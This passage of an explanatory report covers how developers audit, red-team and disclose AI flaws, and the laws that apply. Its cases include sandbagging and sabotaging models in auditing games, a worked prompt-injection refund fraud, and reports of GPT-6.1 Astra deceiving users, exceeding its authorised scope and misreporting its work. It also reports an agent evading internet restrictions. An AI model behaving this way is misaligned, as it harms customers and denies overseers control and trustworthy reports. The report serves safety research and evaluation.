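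This matters less for a developer than it did for the auditors. If training on one worked example restores the hidden ability, the developer can measure what the model can do without deciding whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for now, but warn that passwords may create shallower underperformance than a model's own goals would.

The makers' effort made a large difference. In a practice game with simpler models, the auditors caught one of two sandbaggers, were moderately suspicious of the other, and accused no harmless model. The two games together had only ten models and one team of auditors, which is too few to calculate a reliable recall.

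### A rehearsal of a real audit

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless versions. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations with each model. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge all five models and got every one right.

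Petri's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always described the sabotage correctly, but the overall summaries left it out, and averaging in thousands of other scores hid it. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself. A developer who reads only the summary of an automated audit could miss a model that has written that it wants to sabotage the company.

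The audit caught all three saboteurs, but three is a small sample. An auditor with a true recall of only 37% would still catch all three about one time in 20. The saboteurs also didn't try to hide, and they misbehaved in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the audit more chances to catch them.

### Planting cases for a monitor

The shop could test a monitor the same way, by slipping 200 invented fraud attempts into a month of its agent's correspondence, with a hidden label so that no money leaves the account. If the monitor flags 150 of them, its recall is 75%, with an uncertainty range of about 69% to 81%. With only 20 planted emails and 15 flags, the range would be roughly 50% to 90%. Both estimates cover only the kinds of fraud the staff thought to plant.

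If the reviewers don't know which emails are fake, the exercise also tests what happens after an email is flagged. A test that counts only flags would have recorded OpenAI's June 2026 network alert as a success, even though staff let the run continue.

Lamerton and Roger tried a version of this on training data. They mixed conversations that teach the secret loyalty into ordinary chats, drew 100 at random from each mixture, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was. They report that this picked out planted examples even when they were rare, although precision fell as the planted share of the mixture shrank. At the lowest share, 3.1%, a sample of 100 would contain about three planted conversations, too few to measure recall. Still, checking the data looks more promising than questioning the finished model, at least for a developer who controls the data.

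### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

Planted flaws may be unrealistically easy to find. Researchers usually add them through brief extra training on one subject, which can leave traces in the model's internal states. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* by planting three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models using seven methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, regardless of method.

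They then used activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's internal states in words. An investigator using these descriptions identified the quirk an average of 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, and 16.3% of the time in models that had picked it up by imitating another model's answers. Mixing the quirk into a model's ordinary training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise, also tended to make it harder to find. The best results generally required an earlier version of the model for comparison, and auditors of a real system may not have a suitable one.

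The models had only about a billion parameters, and nobody knows whether the same gaps would appear in larger models. But the study weakens any claim that a tool works when the evidence is that it found one set of planted flaws. *How to train your model organism* (2026) similarly found that measures of how realistic a planted flaw is correlate with how easily auditors find it, though it didn't show that one causes the other.

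Planted flaws could also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that the models' makers trained the underperformance in directly, so the models never had to plan it in writing. A model that developed the habit by itself might reason about it in writing that a monitor could read. But it might also adapt to the auditors, which Cedar and Oak couldn't do.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether gains measured on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. That seems right, so a developer shouldn't present recall measured in an auditing game as recall for natural flaws. If auditors miss a planted flaw that the model demonstrably has, their method can miss flaws of that kind. Success with flaws planted in one way shows much less, as the gap between AuditBench's easiest and hardest models shows.

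### Estimating unseen flaws from overlap

Another approach needs no planted flaws. Suppose two teams test the shop's agent separately. One finds 30 flaws and the other 20, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30 flaws, or 40%. If it found 40% of all the flaws, its 20 findings imply a total of 50:

```
estimated total:  30 × 20 / 12  = 50
found so far:     30 + 20 − 12  = 38
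still unseen:     50 − 38       = 12
```

Biologists use this method to count animals. Geer (2015) proposed using it to estimate the number of security flaws in software. In Geer's example, somebody bands 41 frogs and a week later catches 62, six of them banded. The simple formula gives an estimate of 424 frogs. Geer prefers a corrected version, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, giving 377. For the shop, the correction only changes the estimate from 50 to 49, because the overlap is larger.

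The method assumes that every frog is equally likely to be caught, but some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose the agent has 100 flaws, half of which appear only in Norwegian, and neither team speaks it. If the teams find 30 and 20 of the other 50, they will have about 12 in common, and the formula will again estimate a total of 50 flaws. The teams would actually have missed 62.

A milder version of this problem affects almost any pair of teams, because both find the obvious flaws first. That increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Shared tools probably make the problem worse. Lang (2026), at the software company Red Hat, reported that independent groups using language models were submitting the same flaws in ordinary software before anyone had published them. Two red teams that rely on the same model could find nearly all the same flaws and wrongly conclude that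 few remain.

The estimate can also be too high. If the shop asks one team to look for refund fraud and the other for privacy leaks, they will have few findings in common however thorough they are. Somebody also has to decide which findings are the same flaw, and if the teams report differently worded emails that exploit one weakness, counting them separately reduces the overlap and raises the estimate.

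A related method, Good–Turing estimation, works with a single random sample. Suppose a monitor records 200 failures in the shop's traffic, and ten of them are the only examples of their kind. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 10 in 200, or 5%. The estimate covers only failures that the monitor can recognise.

No one seems to have published an overlap estimate for the flaws in an AI model. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* revives Geer's method, but for ordinary software that AI now searches for vulnerabilities. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses Good–Turing statistics to estimate how often a machine-learning system will encounter conditions that its data barely covers. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses them to estimate how many theorems a language model can state but hasn't yet.

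Planting flaws would be a good way to test the overlap method before relying on it. If a developer planted 50 flaws and the overlap between two teams' findings suggested there were only 30, the difference would measure how far the teams' shared blind spots had lowered the estimate.

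## From a finding to a fix, a disclosure or a legal duty

After a red team or a monitor finds a flaw, the developer has to reproduce it, decide how serious it is, choose a fix and check that the fix works. An outsider who finds a flaw needs a safe way to report it. The law sometimes requires the developer to inform a government.

### Reproducing and rating the flaw

Suppose the furniture shop's red-teamer emails a complaint with a receipt attached that contains a hidden instruction, and the agent refunds £300 for an order that never existed. She sends the same email 200 times to a test copy of the agent, which pays 30 times, or 15%. Then she changes one thing at a time. The agent pays about as often when she moves the instruction into the email itself, and never when she deletes the instruction. Without these trials, a programmer might have blocked only attachments, which would not have stopped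 refunds triggered by instructions in the email itself.

She can rate the flaw using Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's definition of risk, which combines likelihood, exposure and impact. The attack works 15% of the time, anyone with an email address can try it, and each success costs £300. A fraudster who sent 100 such emails could expect to make about £4,500. If a clerk had to approve every refund above £50, the same emails would bring in at most about £750, so the flaw would be less severe even though the model had not improved.

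Majumdar and colleagues accept that an organisation may leave some of a red team's findings unfixed, as long as it knows about them.

### Choosing a remedy

The quickest remedy is a filter that blocks emails containing the hidden instruction. The shop could install one in an afternoon, but the fraudster could get past it by rewording the instruction. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that attackers can also change the formatting, alphabet or language while keeping the meaning, so a filter that matches particular words is fragile. Such a filter also doesn't fix the underlying weakness, which is that the agent follows instructions in material it was only supposed to read.

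In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that a simple, repetitive request could make ChatGPT reproduce passages of its training data, including people's contact details. They argued that blocking such requests would stop this one attack but leave the passages memorised by the model, so another attack might extract them.

The developer could address the weakness itself by retraining the model on many hidden instructions, in different wordings and kinds of document, and rewarding it for ignoring them. This takes longer, and the shop can't do it because it rents the model. The model may also learn to resist only attacks that resemble the training examples.

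Narrower permissions avoid that problem. If the payment software refuses any refund without a matching order, the agent cannot issue one, however the email is worded. But the restriction also stops the agent from making a goodwill payment to a customer whose order is missing from the database. OpenAI took a similar approach after its agents got onto the internet during training. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access.

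While working on a repair, a developer can also watch the model more closely, though this can take a lot of computing power. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, OpenAI has accepted a 20% computing overhead for its new safety monitoring. If none of these remedies is good enough, the developer can delay the release.

### Why a fix can cause refusals elsewhere

A model trained to refuse one kind of request often refuses similar but harmless requests too. Suppose the retrained agent stops 15 more fraud attempts among the shop's 10,000 weekly emails, but also turns away an extra 1% of honest customers, or about 100 people, perhaps because they quote their bank's instructions about refunds. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much a fraud costs, and the shop will only notice it if it measures both numbers.

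OpenAI had to make a similar adjustment before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026. The model's system card, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that Astra had become less resistant to jailbreaks and that OpenAI responded by changing the model's refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. The post describes the regression as only partly mitigated.

OpenAI trained the earlier GPT-6 Astra to refuse more readily when a user had been flagged as potentially high risk. This spares most people the extra refusals, but anyone the monitor flags by mistake, such as a toxicology student, still faces them, and the stricter boundary doesn't apply to attackers the monitor misses. OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones, so better training can sometimes improve safety and reduce needless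 refusals at the same time.

### Retesting

After a repair, the shop's red-teamer should send the original email again, along with new attacks and a set of honest emails that resemble the attacks. If the original email fails 200 times in a row, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.5% on its success rate.

Some customers try to extract a model's hidden reasoning to train a rival model on it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a retest of defences against this, using attacks that adapt to the defence. Automated red-teamers recovered reasoning from an earlier prompt in an average of 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. The drop is too large to be chance unless the tests were very small. However, the figures come from OpenAI's own red-teamers, and they don't show which change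 caused the drop, because OpenAI changed the model and the safeguards together.

Developers can also turn an incident into a test. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time.

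However, the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the intended target relies on. This result and that of OpenAI's own test can both be correct, because OpenAI may have fixed the behaviour its test measures but left a related one in place.

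### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

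Most of the detail comes from the Wall Street Journal, which first reported the story on September 28, and from outlets that repeated it. The Journal reported that OpenAI had planned an October launch and that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. The model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, or failed to disclose accurately what it had and hadn't done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it could turn to external tools or services even when this might be unsafe.

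The same model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or giving up before a task is complete. Jain told the Journal that it was hard to balance reducing laziness against keeping the model within bounds. At the furniture shop, an agent that can't find an order could stop and ask, which a manager might call lazy, or search a colleague's mailbox without permission. Training that rewards finished tasks favours searching the mailbox unless the developer also penalises it.

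None of these reports gives a failure rate, the number of tests or the score needed for release. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, or whether another company would have released it. The decision is still good evidence that internal testing can stop a commercial launch. Mint reports that the agent that got around OpenAI's internet restrictions on September 20 was a different model, so the decision wasn't directly related to that agent.

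OpenAI planned to find the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends. GPT-6.2 Astra followed less than two months later. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by thezvi, says the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. The card covers this in a section called "Blocker Deception".

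That sounds close to one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. The passages that thezvi quotes compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so they don't show how much OpenAI improved on GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, so a similar score on an alignment test is somewhat less reassuring.

### Reporting a flaw from outside

A customer or an academic who finds a flaw can report it to the developer's bug bounty, but the developer pays only for flaws within the bounty's scope. When OpenAI opened its general programme in 2023, it paid for conventional security flaws, such as a leak of payment details, but not for jailbreaks. It asked people to report problems with the model's behaviour through a separate form.

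Developers have since offered bounties for some jailbreaks. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got ChatGPT's agent to answer ten forbidden biology questions. Applicants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. Secrecy makes sense for a working attack on a biology safeguard, but an agreement this broad also keeps the public from learning how often the safeguard failed or whether OpenAI fixed it.

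Testers who work without a developer's permission could lose their accounts or be sued. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids unauthorised access to computers, and many developers' terms of service forbid attempts to get around safeguards. In 2022, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Act for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover testing a model for racial bias, which is arguably not a security flaw. In 2024, the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt research on bias and other faults in generative AI from a copyright rule against bypassing digital locks.

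*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system for coordinated disclosure of AI flaws. Testers would use a standard report form to list the affected systems, explain how to reproduce the flaw and say how often it appears. Developers would accept reports about a much wider range of flaws than a typical bounty covers, and promise not to punish testers who follow published rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company it concerns.

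Developers could object that this would bring them a flood of poor reports, especially now that anyone can have a model write one. The standard form would help a little, because a report with a reproducible input and a measured rate is quick to check. Promising legal protection costs a developer less than paying a bounty, and refusing it to people who follow the rules seems hard to justify.

### Flaws that several models share

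In tests of its hacking ability, GPT-6 Astra found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company was disclosing them to the maintainers. Software bugs are usually handled this way, because the maintainers can fix the code, publish an update and announce the flaw once most users have installed it.

When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, no single company can fix it for all of them. In Gray Swan's second competition, one person's family of attacks worked against nine models. In 2023, Zou and colleagues had already shown that text strings developed on open-weight models could also jailbreak commercial chatbots whose internals they could not access. The companies' models had probably learned similar weaknesses from similar data and training methods. They shared no faulty code, so each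 company would have to find its own remedy and test it on its own model.

When several companies' models share a flaw, reporting it to one company leaves the others exposed. Telling them all makes it hard to decide when to publish, because a public description is safe only once the slowest company has finished its fix, and copies of an open-weight model may never be fixed. Coordinators such as the CERT Coordination Center in the US handle shared flaws in software, but in software the same corrected component often works for everyone.

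In 2025, the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats with each other. Outside researchers aren't party to that agreement and still have to find the right contact at each company, whether or not it is a member. The coordination centre in the 2025 proposal would fill this gap.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main legal duties to test or monitor AI come from the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's HB 3773.

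| Law | Who must comply | From | Main duty | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, largest models | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | August 2, 2025 | Test adversarially; report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office, with enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and, in part, the organisations that use the systems | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 | Monitor systems in use; report serious incidents | National authorities |
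| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | January 1, 2026 | Publish safety information; report critical incidents | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the attorney general can sue |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of similar models | January 1, 2027 | Much the same, with faster reporting | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue |
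| Illinois HB 3773 | Employers | January 1, 2026 | Avoid discriminatory use of AI in employment | The Department of Human Rights |

**The largest models in the EU.** The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

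The code of practice turns these broad duties into specific ones. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it obeys the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. Signatories must send a first report within two days if a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators, unless they can't find qualified ones or the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe.

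The code also gives testers some of the protection they have asked for. Signatories promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators they give access to, if the evaluators respect users' data, don't endanger the public and follow the company's disclosure procedure. A company can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days. It isn't clear that the promise not to retaliate also covers people who test a model through an ordinary account.

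**High-risk systems in the EU** include AI that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Their providers will have to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetimes. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will begin later for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, than for other high-risk systems.

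**California's** SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and use outside evaluators, but it doesn't prescribe particular tests. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents. Fines go up to $1 million per violation.

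The definition of a critical incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test meant to provoke it doesn't count. The Hugging Face attack caused no reported injuries, so California might have had no right to a report about it unless it fitted the fourth category. Attorneys general have other powers, and The Next Web reports that 15 of them ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence from the incident, including any notes that its agents had left for future versions of themselves.

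New York will require developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Illinois law instead extends the state's civil-rights rules to AI in hiring, promotion and dismissal. It doesn't order employers to test their software, but an employer that never examines the results could break the law without noticing.

The furniture shop falls outside nearly all of these rules because it didn't train the model, and an agent that handles refunds isn't on the EU's high-risk list. But the shop is still responsible for what the agent tells customers. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about refunds.

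### Guidance and pledges

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) and its 2024 supplement on generative AI recommend testing before release, red-teaming and procedures for reporting incidents. Both are voluntary, but laws can give companies a reason to follow them. Since January 2026, a company accused of breaking Texas's AI law has had a defence if it discovered the violation through its own red-teaming, or if it substantially complies with the supplement.

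Companies have also made promises that go further than American law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company could watch training and internal use, which outside testers can't do with a few days' access to a nearly finished model. Their independence will depend on who pays them, what they are allowed to see and whether they can publish without permission.

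On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. No court can enforce the accord, so a signatory that dismissed its auditor would break a promise to the president without breaking the law. In California, however, a large developer that commits to outside evaluation in its published safety framework must follow that framework.
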